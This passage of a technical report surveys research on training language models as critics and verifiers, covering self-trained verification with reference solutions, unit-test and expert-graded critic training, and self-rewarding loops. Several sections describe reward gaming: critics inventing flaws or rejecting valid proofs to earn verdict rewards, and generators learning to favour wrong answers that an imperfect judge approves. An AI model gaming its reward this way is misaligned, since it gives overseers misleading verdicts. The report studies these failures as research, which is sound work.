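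On simpler tasks with exact answers, discrimination was ahead on logic puzzles, while critique was ahead on addition and reading comprehension. Part of critique's lead could come from the method. A person throws out invalid criticisms, so a model can gain by offering low-confidence objections. Conversely, a verdict can be right for reasons that wouldn't make a useful critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might recognise a summary's author by writing style and predict errors because that author tends to make them.

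The researchers had trained their models only to imitate human examples, and did not know whether the improvement in self-critique would persist if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning.

### Stronger solvers as checkers

Early evidence suggested that models that are better at solving problems are also better at checking answers. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, found that only large models judged answers noticeably better than chance, and that models judged least accurately on the questions where they were least certain of the answer.

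Later studies separate the checker's ability from the difficulty of what it checks. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers. Across all problems, a model's balanced accuracy as a checker rose almost linearly with its own success at solving problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, even for checkers that were better solvers. The checkers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were checking. In 39% of the cases where they wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution.

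The strength of the generator mattered at least as much. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong ones carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. A verifier's error rate therefore depends on both models and can rise even if the verifier stays the same.

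*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems to study how verification depends on whose solutions a model checks. It measured how much a solver would gain by trying again until the verifier accepts an answer. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall. But they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models of the same family, and they gained no more from checking their own work than weaker solvers did.

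Some of this is expected, since a better solver has less to gain and probably has trouble seeing the mistakes it still makes. Verdicts on solutions from other model families give a fairer comparison, because those solutions stay largely the same as the verifier improves. On these, the Qwen models were clearly more useful verifiers after post-training (the training that follows pre-training) than before. But post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so practice at solving may not explain all of the improvement.

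The type of task matters too. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most with mathematics and with logic puzzles such as sudoku, where checking a completed grid is much faster than filling one in. It helped less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it.

The clearest evidence that checking is more than one ability comes from proofs. Kong and colleagues ranked 11 models, including the leading ones of mid-2026, separately on writing proofs and on checking them, using 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Proving ability had a correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs, −0.49 with accepting valid ones, and 0.21 with a combined checking score. With only 11 models, that last figure is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

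Better provers were thus stricter checkers, and sometimes too strict. Across the full set of proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or unusual notation as a real error. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, mostly because it missed faulty reasoning of a kind it seldom produced itself, so a model that can avoid a mistake may still miss it in someone else's work.

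### Training one skill and testing the other

Comparisons between existing models cannot show what training does, because those models differ in many ways at once. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. They trained two versions of each model with GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems. One version was rewarded for correct answers. The other was shown its own answers, half of them correct and half wrong, and was rewarded only for identifying which were correct.

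Both versions then judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and solved problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to verify | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
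| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check solutions. The results for the two smaller models support this, since training on solutions left one unchanged as a judge and made the other worse. But training the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, to solve problems raised its accuracy as a judge by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training it to verify. Solving may start to teach checking once a model is large enough, or the largest model's gain may be due to chance. Three sizes are too few to tell, and they did not test larger models or subjects other than mathematics.

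Accuracy alone also doesn't show what kind of judge each version became. If 60% of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would match the 3-billion-parameter model's score before training. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested whether the verdicts were useful by having the smallest model answer each question many times and choose among its answers by majority vote, with or without its own verdicts. On MATH500, the verdicts of the version trained to verify raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4%, while those of the version trained to solve lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0%, a change of only six problems in each case.

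More surprisingly, models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, as the last two columns show. They also used fewer tokens, about a quarter as many per problem at 7 billion parameters. However, the 7-billion-parameter model trained to verify did worse on some sets than the one trained to solve, scoring 11.7% against 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave a higher average than training on solutions alone at every model size.

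One explanation is that the models learned to notice their own mistakes while working. When Chen and colleagues gave them partial solutions with errors inserted by another model, the version trained to verify recovered most often. Another possibility is that learning to verify mathematics is partly practice at solving it. Zhou and colleagues saw verifiers solve the problem themselves before giving a verdict, and rewarding correct verdicts would reinforce solving it well. If so, the result may not extend to work that models can check without redoing it.

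Practice at solving can also affect different kinds of checking differently. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model by RLVR in five areas, including mathematics, programming and tool use. Training in all areas at once worked about as well on the tasks as merging separately trained models, but it severely weakened the model's ability to verify the steps of a solution. Practice in using tools over several turns strengthened that ability.

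### Verifying without being able to generate

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can learn to recognise correct work without learning to produce it, even if it is a type of verifier that seems especially likely to need both skills. A critic is therefore not necessarily limited to checking work it could produce itself.

This type, an implicit reward model, is an ordinary language model whose own probabilities serve as its verdicts. It scores a response y to a prompt x by how much more likely training has made it:

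r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x) / p0(y | x))

Here p0 is the probability before training, q is the probability after training, and β is a fixed positive number. Raising the score of a correct response means making the model more likely to write it, so learning to verify seems to involve learning to generate.

Razin and colleagues call such a model a verifier with margin δ if, for every prompt, each correct response scores at least δ higher than each incorrect one. It then ranks every correct response above every incorrect one. Write P0 for the total probability of all correct responses before training and Q for the total after it. The theorem states that a model can be a verifier with margin δ even if, for every prompt,

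Q ≤ P0 × exp(δ / β)

The reweighting formula from earlier in the report gives an example. Suppose we multiply the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), leave the incorrect ones unchanged, and then divide every probability by the number Z that makes them sum to 1. Correct responses then score δ − β log Z and incorrect ones score −β log Z, so the difference is exactly δ. Since Z is at least 1, the total probability of correct responses grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β).

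With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, as in the earlier case, the probability of writing a correct response rises from one in a billion to only about 0.002%, or about once in 45,000 attempts, even though the model ranks every pair perfectly. With a smaller margin, the model would rank just as well, but its generation would improve even less.

Razin and colleagues extend this to problems of growing size. They call a model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct response shrinks no faster than some fixed inverse power of the prompt's length, so a manageable number of attempts will usually produce one. If the starting model is not an efficient generator, a verifier built from it need not be one either, because multiplying by a constant cannot offset a chance that shrinks faster than any inverse power.

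They tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. If A is linked to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, the order A, B, C, D works, but A, C, B, D fails because A is not linked to C. Checking a route only requires looking up each link, but computer scientists know of no fast method for finding one in every large network.

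Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on pairs of one valid and one invalid route through a network. On new networks, it ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. When it was asked to generate routes, it produced no valid ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

The theorem establishes that such a verifier can exist, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. It applies to rankings, not written criticism. It is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that learning to verify improved solving. Checking a route is very different from finding one, but checking a mathematics answer without a worked solution often means solving the problem again.

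### What carries over from solvers to critics

Some of the evidence about solvers applies directly to critics. A written critique is a response like any other, so the reweighting formula applies to it, and a training loop can reinforce only the critiques it samples. The experiments on combining skills suggest that practice in finding simple flaws could help a critic find more complex ones, though they did not test this.

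A model's score as a solver does not establish how well it checks solutions. The small Qwen models and GPT-5.5's overlooked errors show that a high score does not prove good checking, and a model with a low score may still check well, particularly where checking takes much less work than solving. The crossovers are based on pass@k, so they are not evidence about yes-or-no verdicts.

The largest difference is the reward. Rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning much more strongly than rewarding correct verdicts does. When a solution is flawed, a critic that invents a flaw gives the same correct verdict as one that finds the real flaw. Including sound solutions in training penalises a critic that always objects, but not one that can tell from the style that a solution is wrong and then makes up a reason. Training on verdicts could therefore improve discrimination more than critique,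 and so widen the gap between them that Saunders and colleagues hoped to close.

Kong and colleagues' training experiment fits this concern. They trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on proofs marked by experts. Rewarding only its verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 76.1% to 65.5%. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from rejecting more proofs, whether or not they were valid. When the reward also depended on the verifier's reasons, it rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs and accepted 66.1% of the valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the advantage over rewarding verdicts alone is uncertain.

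To find out whether training gives a critic new abilities, researchers would need a version of pass@k for explanations. They could have the base critic and the trained critic review solutions with known flaws many times, then count the flaws each critic explains correctly at least once and the false objections it raises. If the trained critic explained flaws that the base critic missed every time, that would be evidence that training created a new ability, at least within the number of attempts tested. Grading so many comments takes a reference solution or an expert's list of flaws, which developers can also use to train the critic.

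## Training a critic with answers it will not have later

A model that misses a flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct solution. Several groups use this to train critics. They show a model a flawed solution and a reference solution, have it use the reference to criticise the flawed one, and then train it to give the same criticism without the reference.

A problem from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) shows why a reference answer helps. A sequence starts with the numbers from 1 to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The problem asks what number the sequence approaches. A generator took the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1,010, and an untrained model checked the solution and accepted it. The right answer is 1,347, because the larger starting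 numbers stay in the running average longer and so count more. A checker given that answer can tell that the solution is wrong and look for the step that gives every term equal weight.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a reference helps a model solve problems. Continuing from its own failed partial solutions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model recovered the right answer in 37% of cases without a reference and in 77% with one. A reference for an unrelated problem did not help. Some of the gain may come from copying, since the reference contains the answer. A critic can also copy, by reporting that the final number is wrong without having found the mistake.

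### One step of self-trained verification

Wu and Raghunathan call their method self-trained verification. The model they train, which they call a verifier, also explains its verdicts, so it is a critic as well. One model plays two roles under different prompts. The student sees the problem and an attempted solution, and the teacher also sees the reference solution. A training step runs as follows:

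1. A generator attempts a training problem.
2. The student writes a verdict and a critique.
3. At each point in the student's text, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

This technique is called on-policy self-distillation. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces the idea of teaching with information the learner will later lack back to Vapnik and Vashist's work in 2009.

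Let x be the problem, y the attempted solution, s the reference solution and z a verdict with its critique. V(z | x, y) is the student's probability of writing z, and V*(z | x, y, s) is the teacher's. Training minimises

average of D(V(z | x, y), V*(z | x, y, s)) + λ × L

where the average runs over problems and the generator's attempts at them. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions agree and log 2, or about 0.69, if they have nothing in common. L is a reinforcement learning term that rewards verdicts for agreeing with the known answer, and λ sets its weight.

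Suppose the student is about to give its verdict and assigns 90% probability to "correct" and 10% to "incorrect", while the teacher assigns 5% and 95%. The divergence at that point is about 0.43, and training pushes the student strongly towards "incorrect".

STaR and RLVR reinforce only what they sample. Distillation avoids this limit because the teacher's probabilities cover every possible next token, including those the student did not choose, so they can correct the student even when all its critiques miss the flaw. The reweighting formula also does not bound the result, because the target is no longer the base model's distribution multiplied by a function of the reward.

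The student still cannot learn everything the teacher does. If the teacher's critiques mention that the answer should be 1,347, the student, which does not have the reference answer, learns to make up answers. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) gives a prompt that guards against such leaks. The teacher must read the attempt before the reference and, for each error, copy a short quotation from the attempt, never from the reference.

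*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* state the limit precisely for a closely related loss. At each point, the student can at best match the teacher's probabilities averaged over all references possible given what the student sees. The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the reference, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

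*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example. A response is a string of T zeros and ones and counts as correct if all its digits are the same. The student writes random digits, so for T = 10 it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher is given the student's last digit in advance and repeats it throughout, so it always succeeds. But for the student that digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so averaging the teacher's digits over both cases gives the same even split the student started with, and the student learns nothing.

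In mathematics the problem determines the answer, so a strong enough student could work out whatever the reference shows. A weaker student in practice has to guess, but it can still learn to notice that a solution weights all terms equally, because that is visible in the attempt. If the teacher only compares final numbers, the student learns little more than how often to reject solutions.

### What the trained critic adds

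Wu and Raghunathan tested the critic in a loop with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, as the generator. The generator writes a solution, the critic accepts it or says what is wrong, and the generator revises, for up to 20 rounds. They used two sets of about 150 competition problems. Qwen3-8B had solved each "hard" problem in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts and each "hardest" problem in none. The training problems came from the same two difficulty bands, and the researchers removed test problems that closely resembled training problems.

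With the trained critic, 5.5% of the final solutions on the hardest set were correct, about twice as many as with an untrained critic. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, solved 2.7% without a critic. On the hard set, 27.4% were correct with the trained critic, compared with 20.6% with an untrained critic and 17.8% for Qwen3-32B.

The gains on science questions were much bigger. On the hardest of these, Qwen3-8B scored 1.5% alone, 2.1% with an untrained critic and 21.0% with a trained one. Qwen3-235B, about 30 times as large, scored 8.0% alone.

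The comparison with larger models gives the loop an advantage, because it can write 21 solutions and 20 critiques while the larger model writes one solution. Qwen3-8B had also failed each of the hardest science questions 32 times but solved 1.5% of them when it tried again, so they were not strictly beyond its ability. And if a question has only a few plausible answers, a critic that only rejects wrong ones can lead the generator to the right one by elimination.

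Smaller critics also helped. With the same generator on the hard mathematics set, a trained 4-billion-parameter critic reached 26.4%, one point below the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. A trained 1.7-billion-parameter critic reached 21.7%, about the same as the untrained 8-billion-parameter one. A critic can therefore help a generator twice its size, at least within one model family. But the critic had the advantage of training on reference solutions to problems that this generator rarely or never solved.

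Other ways of training the critic worked much less well. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly. Adding a reward from a second model that graded the critiques had little effect, although Wu and Raghunathan had to use GPT-5.2 as the grader because they had no access to one trained for the purpose. Fine-tuning the student on critiques written by the teacher did not help. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a student trained this way learns to continue the teacher's text and goes wrong when it has to continue its own.

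Training improved both the critic's verdicts and its explanations. When the trained and untrained critics accepted the same share of solutions, the trained critic's acceptances were correct three to five times as often. To measure the effect of the explanations alone, Wu and Raghunathan replaced both critics' verdicts with the true ones. On the hard set, the untrained critic's explanations added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained critic's explanations added another 3.2 points.

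Some of the trained critic's explanations were still wrong. It correctly objected to treating the limit as a plain average on the sequence problem, but its explanation on a problem about a slow watch contradicted itself. It rightly rejected the answer, but said that 140 hours was the wrong elapsed time and then gave 140 hours as the correct one. The untrained critic also rejected that solution, but then concluded that the answer was right.

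### Training the generator with the critic in the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then kept the trained critic fixed and trained the generator, which they call verifier-in-the-loop training. The generator writes a solution, revises it in response to the critic's feedback, and is rewarded if the final answer is correct. They started from a version of Qwen3-8B they had already trained with RLVR until it stopped improving.

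As expected, the generator got better at using criticism. Its first attempts, made before any criticism, also improved. Their success rate rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest set and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard set, while the same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR brought no gain. One likely reason is that criticism turns some failed attempts into successes, which training can then reinforce on problems where it would otherwise stall.

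To find out how much the reference solutions mattered, Wu and Raghunathan compared several versions. The table averages the two sets of problems.

| Further training of the generator | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with the generator criticising itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
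| In the loop, with the trained critic | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A generator that criticised itself without reference solutions achieved about 80% of the gain on first attempts and 70% of the gain after 20 rounds. Most of the generator's improvement therefore came from practice at revising. The training still depended on outside information, because computing the reward required the correct final answers.

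Wu and Raghunathan also examined whether the loop merely concentrates the generator's output on solutions it already favoured. With the trained generator and critic, pass@k generally rose over the first ten rounds. For larger k it eventually peaked and declined, and the peak came later on harder problems. The loop therefore did not narrow the range of problems solved the way RLVR often does, at least until it had run for many rounds.

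They then compared revising a solution r times with writing r + 1 independent solutions and keeping one that the critic accepted. Revising worked better for the base model and for the generator trained in the loop, but not for the generator trained only by RLVR, which had never practised using criticism.

Revision therefore achieves more than this critic could by choosing among independent attempts. But those attempts may have included correct solutions that the critic failed to pick, so the result does not show that revision reached solutions outside the generator's accessible support. The result also concerns the range of the generator's solutions, so it does not show whether the critic can explain a wider range of flaws.

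### Tests, corrections and expert grades

A critic can be trained with reference solutions or with other outside information. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses correct solutions, but its method, SCRIT, selects critiques by the corrections they lead to. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains CTRL, a critic of computer programs, with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs that experts have graded.

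| Method | What goes in | What training rewards | Main result | Did the critic help a stronger generator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trained verification | Reference solutions and known answers | Matching the teacher's critique, and correct verdicts | Hardest science questions solved: 1.5% without a critic, 21.0% with the trained one | Yes, one with twice as many parameters |
| SCRIT | Correct solutions from several models | Imitating critiques whose corrections the model judges sound | Wrong solutions corrected: 39.7% → 50.0% | Not tested |
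| CTRL | Unit tests | Revised programs that pass every test | Hard programming problems solved: 7.9% without a critic, 11.8% after one critique | Yes, on one benchmark |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert grades for proofs and for critiques | Matching the expert's grade, multiplied by a rating of the critique | Average rating of critiques: 0.85 → 0.96 | Not tested |

SCRIT starts with problems that have known answers and collects solutions from seven models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model to be trained, analyses a correct solution, criticises another solution step by step and writes a correction. The same model then checks the correction, and about half of the critiques pass. Tang and colleagues fine-tune the model on the critiques that pass, with the correct solution removed from the prompt.

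Besides correcting more solutions, the trained model became better at locating the first error. Its average score rose from 37.8 to 45.0 on a 100-point scale that balances performance on flawed and sound solutions. But when it reviewed its own solutions, the share that ended up correct rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. The critic writes the corrections itself, so these tests do not measure whether its criticism would help another model. A critic can also do well on them by solving the problem again.

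CTRL trains a critic in two stages. Xie and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write critiques of programs using the results of running them, then fine-tuned it to write such critiques without seeing the results. After this stage alone, the success rate with one critique on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, was 8.36%, the same as with the untrained critic. In the second stage, a fixed generator revised its program after each critique, and the critic earned a reward if the revision passed all the tests. This raised the success rate to 11.76%, the same as with an untrained critic that could read the test results. With five rounds of criticism, the rate reached 16.24%.

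The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, but only CodeContests is a good test of whether it can help a stronger generator, because on the other two benchmarks GPT-4o starts out about level with the critic's own base model. On CodeContests, GPT-4o alone solves 20.6% of problems and the base model solves 7.9%. Five rounds of the trained critic's comments raised GPT-4o's score to 25.5%, while five rounds of GPT-4o's own criticism left it at 20.6%. On LiveCodeBench, however, one round with the trained critic brought GPT-4o to 33.4%, while one round with the untrained critic brought it to 35.4%.

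CTRL rewards any comment that leads to a working program, including one that gives the generator a new solution without explaining the flaw in the old one. Programs revised after the trained critic's comments resembled the originals less than those revised after ordinary self-criticism. The trained critic may have diagnosed flaws more deeply, or its comments may have led to more rewriting.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found another weakness in rewards that depend only on the revision. Critics trained this way remained poor at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and either left too many errors alone or changed too many correct answers. Xi and colleagues therefore trained their critic in two stages, rewarding correct verdicts first and then both verdicts and revisions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with a critic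 trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The CTRL critic's verdicts were correct 71.4% of the time, and the two-stage critic's 85.2%.

Shao and colleagues address invented flaws directly. Their experts grade each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critic predicts the grade and lists the problems it finds. At first, its reward for a properly formatted response was

1 − |predicted grade − expert grade|

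This reward alone would also go to critiques that invent flaws. The researchers therefore had experts rate critiques, trained a second model on those ratings, and multiplied the reward by the second model's rating, so a critique rated 0 receives no reward.

The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic predicted grades as accurately as before. The same model supplied both the ratings and the reward, so part of the rise may reflect critiques that suit that model.

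In the last two rounds of training, the models' own repeated checks replaced the experts' labels. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. It used extensive search, starting with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. Because each generator started from the latest version of the critic, the experiment did not test how well the critic would do against a stronger generator.

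### An old skill and a new one

In self-trained verification and SCRIT, the base model could already compare a solution with a correct one, which allowed it to act as its own teacher. The new skill it learned was finding the flaw without a reference solution.

The base model may already have had this skill too, and training may only have made it more reliable. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In that study, solvers were trained by self-distillation, with teachers that saw different kinds of reference. Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.1 points when the teacher saw a polished solution, but also 1.8 points when it saw no reference and 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem. The advantage of the polished solution was no longer statistically significant after a correction for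 testing several kinds of reference. The teacher ran in a mode meant for longer reasoning and the student did not, so the student could learn from the teacher even without a reference.

SCRIT provides the best evidence that reference solutions matter for critics. Tang and colleagues also trained a version on critiques that the model had written without seeing a correct solution. This version scored 38.7 for locating errors, barely above the base model's 37.8, whereas the version trained with references scored 45.1 in the same comparison. The difference was smaller for correcting solutions, where the model scored 53.0% before training, 55.1% after training without references and 58.3% after training with them. Practice at writing critiques thus improved correction somewhat, but almost all the improvement in locating errors came from the references.

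These experiments don't settle whether this counts as creation under the definition by accessible support, because none measured how often the base critic already explained the same flaws.

In every case, the information came from outside the model being trained, as reference solutions, unit tests, expert grades or correct answers. In SCRIT, the model writes and checks its own critiques, but the answers came from a dataset and the correct solutions from seven other models, although Tang and colleagues describe the method as needing no external supervision. These results show that a critic can learn from outside information and use it on new problems, but not that a model can become a better critic through its own judgement alone.

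### When no reference exists

People will want a critic most for work that nobody has yet done correctly, where there is no reference to train on. One option is to train on solved problems and hope that the skill transfers. SCRIT provides some evidence that it can, since training on mathematics alone raised the share of correct results on science questions from 52.8% to 61.4%, although training on science questions did better, at 67.4%. Both subjects have questions with definite answers, so these results are weak evidence of transfer to research plans or policy arguments.

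If a program can check the final answer, the generator can sometimes supply its own reference solution. When it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, that solution can help a critic explain what went wrong in the other 99. This gives the critic more to learn from than right-or-wrong verdicts. If every attempt fails, however, there is no reference solution to use.

The answer can also come later, from an experiment. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve its results, worsen them or make no difference. They first fine-tuned the critics on critiques by Gemini-3.1-Pro, then rewarded predictions that matched the results of actual experiments. A critic with nine billion parameters was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini.

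That critic also helped Gemini, the stronger model, by choosing which of Gemini's ideas to test. The average score on a set of machine-learning tasks was 41.5 with the critic's selection, compared with 39.9 when Gemini chose for itself and 38.8 with no selection. Nobody needed to know the right answers beforehand, but the method took thousands of experiments, which is practical only when experiments require few resources and failed ones do no harm.

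A reference answer can also mislead a critic. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) warns that judges without a reference tend to credit wrong answers, while judges that rely on references alone give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. A critic trained on one standard solution per problem could similarly learn to object to sound but unusual solutions, and a generator stronger than whoever wrote the references might produce many of these.

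Expert grades avoid this problem if the experts can follow the unusual work. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a critic can learn from grades without reference solutions, but experts still had to judge the first proofs and critiques correctly. Once a generator's work is too hard for the experts to judge, training the critic on more of their grades would also teach it their mistakes.

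## Judges trained on their own judgments

When developers have no reference solutions, tests or expert grades, they can still train a model using its own verdicts. In a closed loop, the model writes several answers to each question, judges them itself, trains on the ones it rates highly and repeats. Because the loop needs no labels, it could in principle continue on problems that nobody knows how to grade.

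The obvious objection is that the model learns only from itself. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) makes this precise with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. Let X be the ability the model should acquire, P(t) its parameters after t rounds, and I(P(t); X) the mutual information between them. If the loop uses no outside signal about X, then

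I(P(t+1); X) ≤ I(P(t); X)

A model trained only on its own judgments cannot gain information about X that its parameters lacked at the start, no matter how many rounds it trains. Outside data or a check against true answers can add information. Yet training without either has raised models' scores, so a model must be able to improve without gaining information.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain such gains as computational. A model may contain the information needed for a good answer but seldom write that answer. They use "sharpening" for any process that moves a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a score that comes from the model alone. The score could be a grade the model writes when asked, or the share of its other attempts that reach the same answer. Their theorems use the log probability of the whole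 response as the score.

Scoring a response this way is easy because the model only multiplies token probabilities. But finding the highest-scoring response is NP-hard in the worst case, and choosing the most likely token at each step can miss that response. The loop therefore draws many responses, keeps the one with the highest score and trains on it. Training stores the result of this search in the parameters, so the model doesn't have to repeat it for each question.

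If training also includes the usual KL penalty, the ideal result is the distribution that Karan and Du's power sampling targets, with α = 1 + 1/β.

The search works only if the favoured response is among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/p0(y\*), where y\* is the response the base model rates highest. If y\* has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this scaling for some idealised families of models, but its target is still the response the base model rates highest.

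Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per problem, kept the most probable one and fine-tuned the model on the kept responses. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, this raised accuracy on competition mathematics by about 19% relative to always choosing the most likely token, but by only about 2% on school word problems. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Without training, picking the most probable response sometimes lowered accuracy. Some models' probabilities were only weakly related to correctness, and others gave short answers with no reasoning the highest probability, because a short text is usually more probable than a long one.

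As with power sampling, sharpening helps only where the model's confidence matches correctness. On the AIME problem about pairs of whole numbers, for example, rewarding the majority answer would have trained the base model towards its wrong answer of 168. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on a model's confidence with rewards based on majority votes among its answers. All the rewards improved the model at first and later made it worse, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices.

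He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences on them were all wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a possible reason. It attributes collapse to coupling between problems that share parameters, where reinforcing an answer to one problem also changes the answers to others.

### How much a model's own verdicts add

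Saunders and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap by letting a model choose between two of its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for any way of filtering or weighting answers. Let p(y) be the generator's probability for an answer y, and w(y) the weight that the verifier's score gives it. A simple filter has w = 1 for answers it keeps and w = 0 for the rest. The reweighted distribution is p(y) × w(y), rescaled to add up to 1, and

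gap = average quality after reweighting − average quality before

For a filter, the gap follows from three numbers. Suppose a share p of answers is correct, and the filter accepts a share a of the correct answers and b of the wrong ones. Then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 73%, a gap of 13 points. The gap is positive whenever the filter accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, so even a lenient judge can help. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the room for improvement. Here it is 13 points out of a possible 40, or 32%.

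They measured both in base models from several families, so that later training wouldn't distort the results. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. In one version, the model reasoned about the answer and scored it from 1 to 10, and the filter kept answers that scored at least 8. The table shows the results for Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K's school word problems.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
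|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

Song and colleagues conclude that the relative gap grows roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The trend is clear in the table, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. But the absolute gap stays near 2 points from 4 billion parameters upwards. Larger models remove a larger share of their mistakes but make fewer to begin with, so one round of filtering improves them about as much as it improves smaller models.

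The gap also depends on which model checks which. It grew when Song and colleagues used a larger verifier and shrank when they used a larger generator, and a small model checking a large one did not always help. The gap stayed below 1 point for every model on factual trivia questions. Checking a sudoku grid is easy in theory, but a model still has to be able to do it. On small puzzles, Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 9% without filtering and 26% with it, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing.

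Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On GSM8K the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Part of the first round's gain came from some models learning the grader's answer format during fine-tuning, rather than from better reasoning.

Coverage also fell over the rounds, with pass@k rising for small k but falling for large k. Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter generator, using either true labels or a 72-billion-parameter judge for the verdicts. The loss disappeared with true labels but remained with the judge. They attribute the loss to an imperfect judge approving some wrong answers, which the generator then learns to favor. This cannot be the only cause, because Strozzi's loop lost coverage even with an exact checker.

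### An error that the judge approves

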